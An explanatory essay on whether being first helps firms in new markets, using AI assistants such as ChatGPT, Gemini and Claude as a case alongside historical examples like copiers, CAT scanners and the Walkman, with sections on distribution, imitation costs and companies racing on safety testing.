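# First-mover advantage in AI products: why early entrants often lose their markets, and what distribution explains

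## What counts as being first, as an advantage and as distribution

First-mover advantage is the gain in profit, market share or survival that a firm gets from entering a new market early. AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots and agents that companies offer to the public, are a current test of the idea. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ahead of its main rivals, and by May 2026 it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026). Yet in March 2026 its share of assistant users fell below half for the first time, according to an estimate in *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) by Sensor Tower, a company that measures app and website use.

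Believers in first-mover advantage can cite the first number, and sceptics can cite the second. One popular explanation for the falling share is distribution, or how a product reaches its users. Google can offer its assistant, Gemini, to people who already own an Android phone or use its other services, and *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) attributes Gemini's growth partly to that reach. But the fastest-growing challenger in the same data was Claude, from Anthropic, which has no phone operating system or search engine of its own, so that kind of reach cannot be the whole explanation.

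The terms of this debate predate AI products. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught "be first" as settled advice, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, then both at Stanford, began to argue over the term at lunch in the summer of 1986, as they recall in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998). Their 1988 literature review, which grew out of those lunches, has more than 6,500 citations. Lieberman now thinks some questions it raised "perhaps cannot be resolved".

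### Pioneers, early leaders and followers

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distinguish several roles that people confuse in everyday talk. An inventor develops patents or important technologies for a new product category. A product pioneer is the first firm to build a working model or sample, and a market pioneer is the first firm to sell one, whether or not it survives. The early leader is the firm with the largest market share during the category's early growth. The business literature adds the fast follower, which learns from the pioneer and enters soon after it. Microsoft is the usual example, as Lieberman notes in *First mover advantage* (2010), an encyclopedia entry.

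In mainframe computers, different organisations filled these roles. Much of the early research took place during the Second World War, and many firms have a claim to be inventors. The product pioneer was the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers built the ENIAC. Remington Rand became the market pioneer in 1951, when it sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau. IBM made its first sale in 1953, to the government laboratory at Los Alamos, and dominated the market by 1955. On these definitions, IBM was both a fast follower and the early leader. But early leaders are often not fast followers. In the categories that Golder and Tellis studied, they entered 13 years after the pioneer on average.

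AI assistants fit the scheme imperfectly. Google described a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, which gives it some claim to be a product pioneer, but it didn't open its public chatbot, Bard (later Gemini), until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free and added a paid subscription in February 2023. Since people mostly use this software free of charge, a free public release has to count as entry for "first to sell" to mean anything.

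People often misremember which company pioneered a product. Golder and Tellis traced personal computers to MITS in 1975 and disposable nappies to Chux in 1950, eleven years before Pampers, although many people think Apple and Pampers were the pioneers. Failed firms leave few records, so a researcher who starts from the firms still in business will mistake the earliest survivor for the pioneer. This error, called survivor bias, makes early entry look safer than it was. Golder and Tellis used documents from the period to reduce it, but conceded that an unknown firm may have preceded the pioneers they named.

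### First in what, when, who and where

Even with the roles defined, "they were first" is an incomplete statement. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), put four questions to it.

A firm can be first with the technology, first to introduce a product or first to develop the market. By convention, researchers use the date the product was introduced. The product may be new to the world, a new generation of an older product, or an existing product in a new country. Samsung was first to enter successive generations of memory chips, long after other firms had created the business. An AI company can likewise be first with a new kind of model in a category that a rival opened.

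"When?" covers both the period used to judge the result and how long the pioneer has the market to itself. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before competitors arrived fell from nearly 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

Researchers often count several firms as first movers in a market, although strictly only one can be first, because firms arrive almost together and entry dates are vague. Lieberman tried to study the dotcom companies of the 1990s but gave up over problems like these. He asked whether two firms that entered two days apart should both be in the sample of first movers.

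The last question, "where?", covers geography and customer segments. In gin, Beefeater was the first premium brand in the United States, while Gordon's held the pioneer's position in Britain. The question also covers how broadly the market is defined, which can reverse the answers to all the other questions.

The standard dispute over which company was first concerns copying machines. Golder and Tellis defined the category as copiers in general, which makes 3M the pioneer, with its 1950 Thermofax, and Xerox a follower that entered in 1959. They quote a September 1959 issue of *Business Week* that counted about 30 manufacturers, most already selling to offices. Lieberman and Montgomery call this definition of the category inappropriate. In their view, Xerox pioneered a different market, copying onto plain paper.

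Golder and Tellis drew categories broadly because, if researchers may narrow the market at will, every successful firm becomes the pioneer of whatever it succeeded at, and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage. They also looked at some narrower categories, including light beer and diet cola, and found the rewards of pioneering no stronger there. But they allowed that a new technology can improve on an old one so much that it forms its own category, which Lieberman and Montgomery say happened with plain paper. Golder and Tellis define a category as a group of products that buyers treat as close substitutes, so the dispute depends on how office buyers in 1959 saw the two machines, and neither side can settle that by choosing a label. A careful researcher can decide how broadly to define the market before looking at who won it.

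Who counts as first in AI also depends on how the market is defined. ChatGPT is an early entrant in a market for "AI assistants" but a late one in a market for "ways to get a question answered online", where Google has a lead of more than two decades. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. This is a weak reason to treat the two as separate markets, because a person can keep using Google while taking half of their questions elsewhere.

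### Share, profit and survival

Economists would prefer to measure a firm's advantage by its profit, but most studies use market share, which is easier to find out, and some use survival. Lieberman and Montgomery (2013) write in *Conundra and Progress* that the three measures "often yield conflicting results".

Measuring success by market share favours the pioneer almost automatically, since the first firm in a market begins with all of it. Keeping that share can cost more than it earns. RCA pioneered colour television in 1954, and its brand still had the highest share when Golder and Tellis wrote, but General Electric, which by then owned the brand, sold the television business because it was not profitable enough. A study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which Lieberman and Montgomery summarise, found that pioneers more generally had higher profits for about 12 to 14 years and lower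 profits after that, apparently because they kept their share but had higher costs. Conversely, a pioneer that let its share fall, or left the market altogether, may have earned well in the years when it had no competitor.

Survival is also a flawed measure of success, because firms sometimes disappear by choice. Golder and Tellis recorded a failure when a firm stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. A start-up whose founders sold it for a fortune could therefore count as a failure if the buyer dropped the name. This may be one reason studies of survival disagree so much. In their research review *Order of Market Entry* (1995), Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban concluded that earlier entrants tend to have larger market shares but that order of entry is unrelated to long-term survival.

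Market share also depends on what is counted. In May 2026, ChatGPT's share was 46.4% by users, according to Sensor Tower, and roughly 53% by website visits, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

However it is measured, a first-mover advantage is by definition a gain caused by the firm's timing. A company with better engineers may both enter first and do well, but perhaps it would have done as well entering third. Economists call this problem endogeneity. Settling it would require comparing the pioneer with the same firm entering later, which nobody can observe.

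### Forms of distribution

Distribution covers several arrangements, which differ in how much they leave for the user to do.

| Form | How the product reaches the user | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The user gets it without choosing | The search engine that answers when someone types a question into a new phone's browser |
| Preinstallation | The maker puts it on the device before sale | The maps app on a new phone |
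| Bundling | The seller supplies it with a product the customer already has | A film-streaming service that comes with a delivery membership |
| App store | The user finds and installs it from a list that the store ranks | The first result when someone searches the store for a document scanner |
| Sales force | Staff persuade organisations to buy | A representative who sells payroll software to a school |
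| Existing customers | The firm offers it to people it already serves | A bank that offers its account holders a credit card |

These forms of distribution overlap but differ. A phone may come with two browsers preinstalled, but only the default opens when the owner taps a link. Large companies combine several forms. Google offers Gemini through Android, its search engine and its Workspace office software, and Amazon has put a shopping assistant, Rufus, in its own shop. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* (2026) argues that ChatGPT has nothing comparable at that scale.

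Distribution is a complementary asset, meaning something a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. Brand, customer support and manufacturing are others. Established firms usually have more of these assets than start-ups do, which is why Lieberman thinks giants should generally aim to be fast followers.

Switching costs and network effects can help a company keep users once its product has reached them. A switching cost is the money, time or effort that a user loses by changing supplier. Staff who have learned one accounting program must learn another, and an airline passenger who changes carriers stops collecting frequent-flyer miles with the old one. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is worth little to someone whose friends all use a different one. An experience good is a product whose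 quality users learn only by using it, such as a restaurant meal or, for most people, an AI assistant. The first company to get someone to try an experience good has a chance to satisfy that customer before any rival does.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing products at once, weakens these advantages because a user can try a second product without giving up the first. It is common with AI assistants. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which the percentages of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116. Many adults use none, so those who do use chatbots have used more than one on average. The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows* (2026) reports that Americans who installed the Claude app in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT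 a month later.

Multi-homing may explain some of the fall in ChatGPT's share. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) lists Sensor Tower's user counts alongside market shares, with 662 million users and 27.7% for Gemini, and 245 million users and 10.3% for Claude. Dividing users by share gives a total of about 2.4 billion for Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT alike. This total is probably the sum of each assistant's separate audience, so a person who uses two assistants is counted twice. If so, ChatGPT's share drops whenever one of its users also takes up Gemini, even if that person uses ChatGPT as much as before.

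### The layers at which companies sell AI

Companies sell AI at three layers, and each has its own order of entry. The bottom layer is the model, the trained system that turns an input such as a question into an output. A developer can license a model, or publish its weights (the numbers learned in training) for others to download and run on their own machines. The middle layer is the programming interface, or API, through which another company's software sends requests to a model that the developer runs, usually for a fee based on the amount of text. The top layer is the finished application, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant, which a person can use without writing software.

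OpenAI opened an API to its GPT-3 model in 2020, more than two years before it released ChatGPT. In the meantime, other companies used the API to sell writing tools to the public. They were ahead of OpenAI in applications but depended on it for the model. Microsoft later built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, so when someone chose Copilot over ChatGPT, OpenAI lost a user for its own application but still earned revenue from its models.

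Distribution also differs by layer. Preinstallation on phones matters a great deal for a consumer application but hardly at all for an API, whose buyers are programmers and purchasing departments. They often buy it through a contract with the cloud provider that already rents them computing power. ChatGPT's share of assistant users covers only finished applications, and a company with a small share there may have a large share among businesses that build on AI models.

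## Theories of why entering early helps or hurts

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three ways an early start can help. A pioneer may gain a lead in technology, take scarce assets before its rivals do, or win customers who would later find it hard or expensive to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects in 1998. Their 1988 review also describes four advantages of followers: they can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, they enter when less is uncertain, new technology can give them an opening, and established firms adapt slowly. None of these advantages is automatic. Lieberman and Montgomery recommend suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism.

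### What an early start can give a pioneer

A lead in technology helps for as long as rivals can't copy it. The pioneer can patent its invention, keep it secret, or rely on the learning curve, the fall in unit costs as a firm gains experience of making something. In a 1984 study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, Richard Levin and colleagues found that lead time and the learning curve were fairly important protections in many industries, and patents in fewer. But when Lieberman studied 39 chemical processing industries with strong learning curves, he found that late entrants still got in because knowledge of the processes spread.

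Scarce assets include raw materials, good shop locations and, potentially most important, a place in customers' minds. A study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, found that early chains kept an advantage with shoppers even though the shops were much alike. In AI, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) names data, computing power and researchers as the scarce inputs. OpenAI's early launch gave it a famous product name but not first claim on these inputs. Large technology companies already controlled most of the data people generate online, and in 2019 Google had more papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, than any other organisation.

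Switching costs force later entrants to spend more to win customers away from the pioneer. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry-timing strategies*, cite a study of European telecommunications in which switching costs helped explain why order of entry affected performance. They also cite a theoretical model in which switching costs always favour early entrants if customers have similar tastes. In that model, if tastes differ, switching costs help early entrants only when there is plenty of room for further innovation.

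With network effects, the pioneer has the first chance to build up a large group of users, which then attracts more. But Lieberman and Montgomery report a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which network effects on average shortened the time that pioneers survived, though they helped larger pioneers and those with more radical products. One possible reason for the shorter survival is that a new product may have to compete with the network of an older one. CBS's colour television system failed largely because it could not receive existing black-and-white programmes and existing sets could not receive its colour broadcasts. Colour television took off only after RCA introduced a compatible system.

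### Why buyers stay with a brand that works

A pioneer may keep its customers even if there are no switching costs and later brands are just as good. Schmalensee (1982), in *Product differentiation advantages of pioneering brands*, explained how this can happen with rational buyers when the product is an experience good, one whose quality people can judge only by using it. The first brand has to persuade people that trying it is better than doing without, while later brands have to persuade people who already own something that works.

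Suppose a product is worth $10 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it fails, and any untried brand has an 80% chance of working. At a price of $5, trying the pioneer's brand offers an expected gain of $3 (80% of $10, minus the price). Once the buyer knows it works, buying it again offers a certain gain of $5. An equally good entrant at the same price still offers an expected gain of only $3, so it would have to cut its price to $3 to match the pioneer on the next purchase. A buyer who also considers later purchases would accept a smaller discount, because finding a cheaper brand that works would save money on those too.

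This advantage should be weaker for AI assistants than for most experience goods. Trying a second assistant is usually free and takes a few minutes, and the user can ask both the same question. Past experience also goes out of date when a company replaces the model behind its product. The argument applies more strongly to a bank or hospital choosing a system to handle its records, because a failed trial could be expensive.

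### What followers gain by waiting

A pioneer pays to teach buyers what its product is for, and followers can then sell to people who already know. Followers can also use the pioneer's research. OpenAI showed the public what a chatbot could do, which saved Google and Anthropic some of the work of teaching buyers. But OpenAI had also free-ridden on Google's research, because it built its models on the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

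Waiting also lets a follower see which version of a product buyers want. Many industries settle on a dominant design, a format that suits most customers at a fairly low cost, and a firm that enters just as this happens avoids paying for designs that lose. Waiting can also give other companies time to improve the products that a new one depends on. In the equipment that prints circuits onto computer chips, Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor found that firms that moved early to a new generation did badly if the masks and light-sensitive coatings, which other firms made, were not ready.

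A shift to a new technology can eliminate a pioneer's advantage. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines, but computer systems replaced them when banks needed electronic funds transfer. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered minicomputers but failed when personal computers arrived. A firm can easily miss such a threat because the new technology often develops while sales of the old one are still growing.

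Even a firm that sees the threat may respond slowly. It may have money tied up in factories that suit the old product, or fear that a new product will take sales from its existing one. Large organisations also find it hard to change their routines. Google had a conversational model in 2021 and a search business to protect, so its late release of a public chatbot looks like this kind of inertia, although worry about false answers could also explain the delay.

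Entering early can help and hurt the same firm at the same time. Fosfuri and colleagues describe a test by William Boulding and Markus Christen of three possible ways that pioneering lowers a firm's costs and three that it raises them. The data supported five of the six for both consumer and industrial businesses. The sixth, taking the best position in the market before others can, lowered costs only in consumer goods.

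### How quickly and cheaply rivals copy

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, measured the cost of imitation. His *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study of 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. For 34 products, the data came from actual imitations. Nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating firms supplied estimates. The cost included research, plant, equipment, the start of marketing and any expense of inventing around a patent.

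On average, legally imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. For about half of the products, however, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one product in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had know-how that was not in its patents.

Patents slowed imitators less than many people assume. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of their introduction. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a rival could otherwise work out cheaply, and about 7% for electronics and machinery. In a separate survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within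 about a year.

Firms still had reasons to innovate despite these results. Mansfield found that some innovators had other protection, such as a well-known brand, but more often they expected to make enough money before imitators arrived. This suggests that a first-mover advantage can be worth having even if it lasts only a few years.

None of the 48 products in Mansfield's study was software, and the study is more than forty years old, so its averages do not apply to AI. AI products can be copied quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. This four-month gap is not comparable to Mansfield's imitation times, because he counted from the start of the imitator's research, and DeepSeek may have begun before o1 came out.

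### When a user leaves the pioneer

A simple inequality combines several of these mechanisms. A user leaves the pioneer for an entrant when

**quality lead > network benefit + switching cost**

The quality lead is how much more the entrant's product is worth to the user, leaving aside who else uses it. The network benefit is the extra value the user gets from the pioneer's product because more of the people who matter to them use it. All three terms have to be in the same unit, such as dollars a month, so a one-off switching cost has to be spread over the months the user expects to benefit.

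The first example is a social network, again with invented numbers. A woman has 40 friends, and each uses only one of two networks. Being able to reach a friend is worth 50 cents a month to her. The pioneer has 36 of the friends, worth $18 a month, and the entrant has 4, worth $2, so the pioneer's network advantage is $16 a month. Moving her photographs and contacts would take effort worth $24, or $2 a month over a year, which brings the pioneer's total advantage to $18 a month. The entrant's product is better by only $6 a month, so she stays with the pioneer.

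Her friends may all be in the same position. If everyone moved together, each would gain $6 a month for a switching cost of $2, but nobody gains by moving alone. Once 13 of the 36 friends who use the pioneer's product have moved, the pioneer has 23 of her friends and the entrant has 17, so the pioneer's network benefit falls to $3. That benefit plus the $2 switching cost is $5, which is less than the entrant's quality lead, so she moves too. An entrant therefore does better to start with a small group of people who mainly want to reach one another, such as the students at one college, than to recruit the same number of strangers.

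Suppose a newer AI assistant has the same lead of $6 a month over the pioneer. The user shares a few projects with colleagues, which gives the pioneer a network benefit of $1 a month. Setting up preferences again and learning the new product would take effort worth $12, or $1 a month over a year. The user switches to the newer assistant, and would have done so for any lead above $2 a month.

Multi-homing, or using both products, lets a user adopt the entrant without leaving the pioneer. Suppose the entrant is worth $5 a month more for programming but $4 less for writing letters. Its overall lead is only $1, too little to make the user switch. But if keeping a second account is worth $1 a month in trouble, the user can use the entrant for programming and the pioneer for letters, and be $4 a month better off than with the pioneer alone. A $20 subscription to the second assistant would wipe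 out that gain, so free versions matter a good deal. Because the pioneer keeps the user while losing some of their activity, the loss is hard to see in a count of monthly users.

AI companies can raise the right-hand side of the inequality. An assistant that remembers years of conversations, or connects to a firm's files and software, is harder to replace than one that answers isolated questions. Training models on users' conversations can also create a network effect, because each person's use then improves the product for others. Vipra and Korinek recognised this effect in 2023 but judged network effects relatively minor at the time compared with the savings from operating at large scale.

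The inequality also assumes that users know about the entrant and can judge its quality. Schmalensee's argument suggests that people will value a product less if they have not tried it, so their choice depends on how much better they expect it to be. Some users will never come across the better product.

### The pace of technology and the pace of the market

Whether these mechanisms favour the pioneer depends partly on conditions that no single company controls. Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, focused on two of them, how fast technology changes and how fast the market develops. They had presented the idea to managers in *Harvard Business Review* in 2005. A condensed account in Zawya (2005) gives the predictions for each combination of the two.

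| | Market grows slowly | Market grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | A lasting advantage is most likely | A brief advantage is likely; a lasting one takes strong marketing, distribution and production |
| **Technology changes fast** | A brief advantage is very unlikely, and a lasting one is unlikely without great financial reserves | A brief advantage is possible, but the pioneer is highly vulnerable |

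The market and the technology for vacuum cleaners, for example, both changed slowly. Hoover sold the first commercial upright model with a bag in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. The slow change in technology made it hard for later entrants to offer anything different and gave Hoover time to develop each new group of customers.

After Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, the market grew quickly while the technology changed slowly. The Walkman used mature components and kept the same basic design for a decade, while sales reached about 40 million units. Such fast growth gives followers plenty of customers to win, but Sony had the design skills, brand and marketing to serve the market, and it still held about 48% of it ten years after the launch. A pioneer with fewer resources would probably have lost its lead quickly.

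Pioneers fare worst when the technology improves quickly but the market grows slowly. They lose money for years while they wait for buyers, and by the time buyers arrive, newer entrants may have better products.

When both move fast, the pioneer may do very well for a short time. Netscape, the early web browser, earned its shareholders large gains before Microsoft's success brought the share price down in 1997. The condensed account also cites AT&T, which deployed a cellular telephone system in 1977, but Ameritech opened the commercial service in 1983. This example is weak because Ameritech was still part of AT&T at the time and became a separate company later, through an antitrust settlement.

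The displacement condition helps explain the scheme. Fast technical change lets an entrant offer a large quality lead, and fast market growth means many customers have not yet chosen a product and so have no switching cost. Some later findings are consistent with the scheme. Fosfuri and colleagues cite a study of security software, a turbulent industry, that found no evidence of first-mover advantage, and UCLA Anderson Review mentions a supporting test in European mobile telephony.

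But the scheme has no agreed threshold between "fast" and "slow", which makes it easy to classify a market after seeing who won. It also leaves out how much customers agree about quality. Lieberman and Montgomery note that an entrant with newer technology can overtake a pioneer more easily when buyers rank products similarly. When tastes differ, the pioneer may keep customers who prefer its version.

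AI assistants belong in the cell where the market and the technology both change fast. ChatGPT's growth since 2022 shows how quickly the market has expanded. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, models that reason at length in 2024, and agents that write and test software in 2025, while rivals released comparable products. The basic interface, a text box, has changed much less, but people mostly choose an assistant for what its model can do. OpenAI's large early gain fits this classification, which also implies that its lead should be hard to keep.

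### A 2023 forecast for foundation models

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek applied the same scheme to foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. They chose a different cell, the one containing the Walkman. They expected the market to grow fast because one model could serve many industries. But they thought recent advances might owe more to turning existing technology into products than to new technology, and that progress came in occasional peaks rather than at a rapid, sustained pace.

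They concluded that first-mover advantages would not last by themselves. An incumbent could keep them only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution, and it would also want to make the next jump in capability itself. They expected a highly concentrated market for the most capable models, because training costs a great deal and answering one more question costs little. Training GPT-4 is estimated to have cost more than $100 million. They expected intense competition among less capable models, much of it from models that anyone could download.

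In a well-known memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant barriers against competitors. Vipra and Korinek thought this was wrong for the most advanced models.

They also said their forecast could change if models became able to improve themselves, even incrementally. Technology would then advance at a rapid, sustained pace, and only incumbents that invested even more in research, production, marketing and distribution would gain a lasting advantage.

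Evidence for the 2023 forecast would include that year's leader keeping most of the market while spending heavily on products and distribution, long gaps between jumps in capability, and a fall in the number of companies with leading models. Evidence against it would include rivals repeatedly matching the best model within months, or a later entrant with weaker distribution taking a large share from the leader.

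The assumption that the technology would change slowly now looks wrong, given the releases since 2023. ChatGPT's fall below half of assistant users also suggests that heavy investment has not been enough to hold off followers, although double counting may explain part of the fall, and ChatGPT was still the largest assistant in 2026. Google's gains fit the emphasis on distribution better than the idea that distribution would benefit the incumbent. Claude's growth is harder to explain with either idea.

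The forecast is also difficult to refute in its original form, because its defenders can always say that a leader who lost its position did not invest enough. A fair test would have to specify how much spending is enough before anyone knew the result.

### What a weak advantage would mean for safety

The value of being first also affects how long a company is willing to test a product before releasing it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, examined this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would find tolerable, based on evidence most people would accept. This takes money and time, and may require a company to delay or abandon a system.

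Suppose that skipping three months of tests would let a company release first but add $200 million to its expected losses from accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A company that cares only about profit would skip the tests if being first were worth $500 million, but run them if it were worth $100 million. These invented numbers show why Askell and colleagues concluded that a weak or non-existent first-mover advantage makes companies less likely to cut safety work for speed.

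Competition can make the problem worse through a race to the bottom. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its chances of finishing first and reduces everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut safety work too. If they all do, they may end up in roughly the same order as before but with more dangerous products, a result they would all have preferred to avoid. The race can continue until even the winner gains little.

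Askell and colleagues said they were analyzing more pessimistic scenarios, with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, not predicting that these would happen. They acknowledged that this assumption might be false for AI and cited work arguing that the advantages of entering late often outweigh those of entering early. They also noted that other industries where speed is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals, do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in those industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

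They added a caveat that weakens this comforting conclusion. AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. They would then still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small. A leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. So if early leads in AI are easy to erode, each release may be worth less to the company that makes it first, but the companies may also stay close together, which adds pressure. Which effect is larger depends on how much revenue a lead of a few months brings in, and that can't be determined from theory alone. Very rapid or discontinuous progress would change the calculation, because a short lead could then become a very large one.

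Strong first-mover advantages could improve or reduce safety. They could lead to the concentrated market that Vipra and Korinek expected, where a dominant company would feel less pressure to rush and would bear more of the losses from its own accidents. But they would also give companies more reason to race for dominance.

Companies also have to decide how fast to move before they know how much an early release is worth, so a company that believes in first-mover advantage may hurry even in a market where the advantage turns out to be small. Vipra and Korinek report that after ChatGPT came out, Google, which had long published its AI research freely, began holding papers back until it had turned the work into products.

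## The argument that distribution is the scarce asset

The idea that access to users decides who wins in AI comes from an older theory about who profits from inventions. In 1986 David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, published an article explaining why pioneers with excellent products often earn little from them. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, begins with the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business in the eighth, while later entrants kept making money from scanners.

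### Who profits from an invention

Teece starts with how easily rivals can copy the invention. Protection is tight when the law or the nature of the technology keeps imitators out, as with the secret formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading a description. Teece considers tight protection the exception, which fits Mansfield's finding that patents slowed imitators only modestly. An inventor with tight protection has time to fix a poor first design and build or buy whatever else it needs.

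When copying is easy, the outcome depends on whether the market has settled on a dominant design. Before it has, companies compete over what the product should be. They sell small volumes, so a large sales network helps them little, and their main risk is committing to the wrong version. De Havilland lost so much money and reputation on the Comet, an early passenger jet with technical and commercial flaws, that it could not switch to Boeing's winning design. Once the market settles on a design, companies compete on price and volumes rise. Companies then need factories, service and sales channels that suit the product.

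Who owns these complementary assets then becomes critical. Some are generic, such as the equipment for making running shoes, and an inventor can get them from many suppliers. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed workshops that could repair it, and those workshops were of little use without the engine. If a specialised asset is in short supply, its owner controls a bottleneck. Teece names distribution and specialised manufacturing as common bottlenecks. Heart pacemakers, for example, were easy to copy, so the companies with the best access to specialised marketing did well. He also quotes a participant in the 1980s personal computer industry, who said "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are" when manufacturers were struggling to get shelf space.

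Suppose customers will pay $100 for a device that costs $60 to make, which leaves $40 of profit to share (ignoring the cost of distribution). If several companies can make the device but only one distributor reaches the customers, the distributor can make the manufacturers compete on price until it pays little more than $60. The inventor then earns almost nothing, even if the device sells well.

| | Many distributors compete | One distributor controls access to customers |
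|---|---|---|
| **Hard to copy** | The inventor keeps most of the $40 | The inventor and the distributor bargain over the $40 |
| **Easy to copy** | The price falls towards $60 and customers gain | The distributor keeps most of the $40 |

EMI was in the bottom right-hand cell, or close to it. Its scanner was more complex than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could provide both, and they could take a scanner apart to see how it worked. Technicare led the market by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook it. The case is an imperfect test of the theory, because in 1977 the US government began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as EMI's rivals arrived. EMI also lacked service and support at least as much as it lacked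 a way to reach hospitals.

Teece advises an inventor to contract for assets that many suppliers offer, but to own the critical ones if the invention is easy to copy and the inventor has the time and money to acquire them. Contracting with the owner of a critical asset is risky because that partner may learn the technology and become a better-placed competitor. OpenAI took this kind of risk when it supplied the models for Microsoft's Copilot.

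Many innovators besides EMI have lost to later entrants. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list more than a dozen in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, from the Bowmar pocket calculator to the social network Friendster. These examples don't establish how often pioneers lose, and Teece never claimed that they must. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) gives Intel as a counterexample, because it invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position in the market more than 30 years later.

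### Entering second on purpose

In *Colonizers and Consolidators* (2003), an article in the consultancy Booz's magazine strategy+business, the London Business School economists Costas Markides and Paul Geroski developed a similar idea into advice for large companies. Colonizers open new markets, and consolidators turn them into mass markets. Markides and Geroski argued that few companies can do both, because the skills conflict. A colonizer has to gamble on unproven technology, while a consolidator invests heavily in production, brands and sales channels and then has too much to lose to take that risk. They therefore advised large companies to leave creating markets to start-ups, build ties with a network of them, and enter just as a dominant design is about to emerge. They later named this strategy "fast second". It is more specific than fast following, because the right moment to enter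 depends on the design and may come decades after the pioneer's entry.

*The Innovator's Prescription* (2004), published in strategy+business, recommends five methods, and distribution is only one of them. The others are to offer a good-enough product at a lower price, to make one design look like the coming standard, to reassure cautious buyers, and to support complementary products. Its example of distribution is potato crisps in Britain. In 1960 pubs sold more than three quarters of all crisps, and the main manufacturers had set up their deliveries to supply pubs. Golden Wonder, owned by Imperial Tobacco, began selling crisps through grocers and supermarkets in 1961 as a snack for women and children. It trained a sales force to win over the grocers and spent heavily on advertising and better machinery. Within ten years the market had grown sixfold and Golden Wonder's share had risen from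 almost nothing to 40%.

This story supports the view that distribution matters, but it also shows that owning a channel can be a weak defence. The established manufacturers had the pubs, and they lost ground when a competitor developed another way to reach customers.

The research behind the advice has a serious limit, because Markides and Geroski studied the histories of 20 markets and then 25 companies that had succeeded in scaling up a new market, with no comparison group of companies that tried the same methods and failed. They also offered a test case, digital music players, a market that both Apple and Dell entered late. Dell already had many computer customers, and its player was much cheaper than the comparable iPod, worked easily with Windows computers and came with a larger music shop. Markides and Geroski thought it too soon to pick a winner but called Dell the most formidable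 of Apple's new rivals. Despite these advantages, Dell gave up its player in 2006, and Apple kept its lead.

### Absorbing a rival's product into a bundle

An entrant normally needs a much better product to overcome a pioneer's network effects and switching costs. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) describes a way around this. A platform is a product through which users deal with one another or with outside suppliers, as players and game developers do through a games console. In platform envelopment, the owner of one platform copies another platform's function and offers it in a bundle with its own to the users both platforms share.

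RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming audio and video in 1998. It gave its player away and charged broadcasters for the server software. Microsoft then included a media player in Windows and added the matching server software to its operating system for businesses at no extra cost. Microsoft's version had no major functional advantage, but RealNetworks quickly lost share. It had to compete with a free product in server software, where it earned its money.

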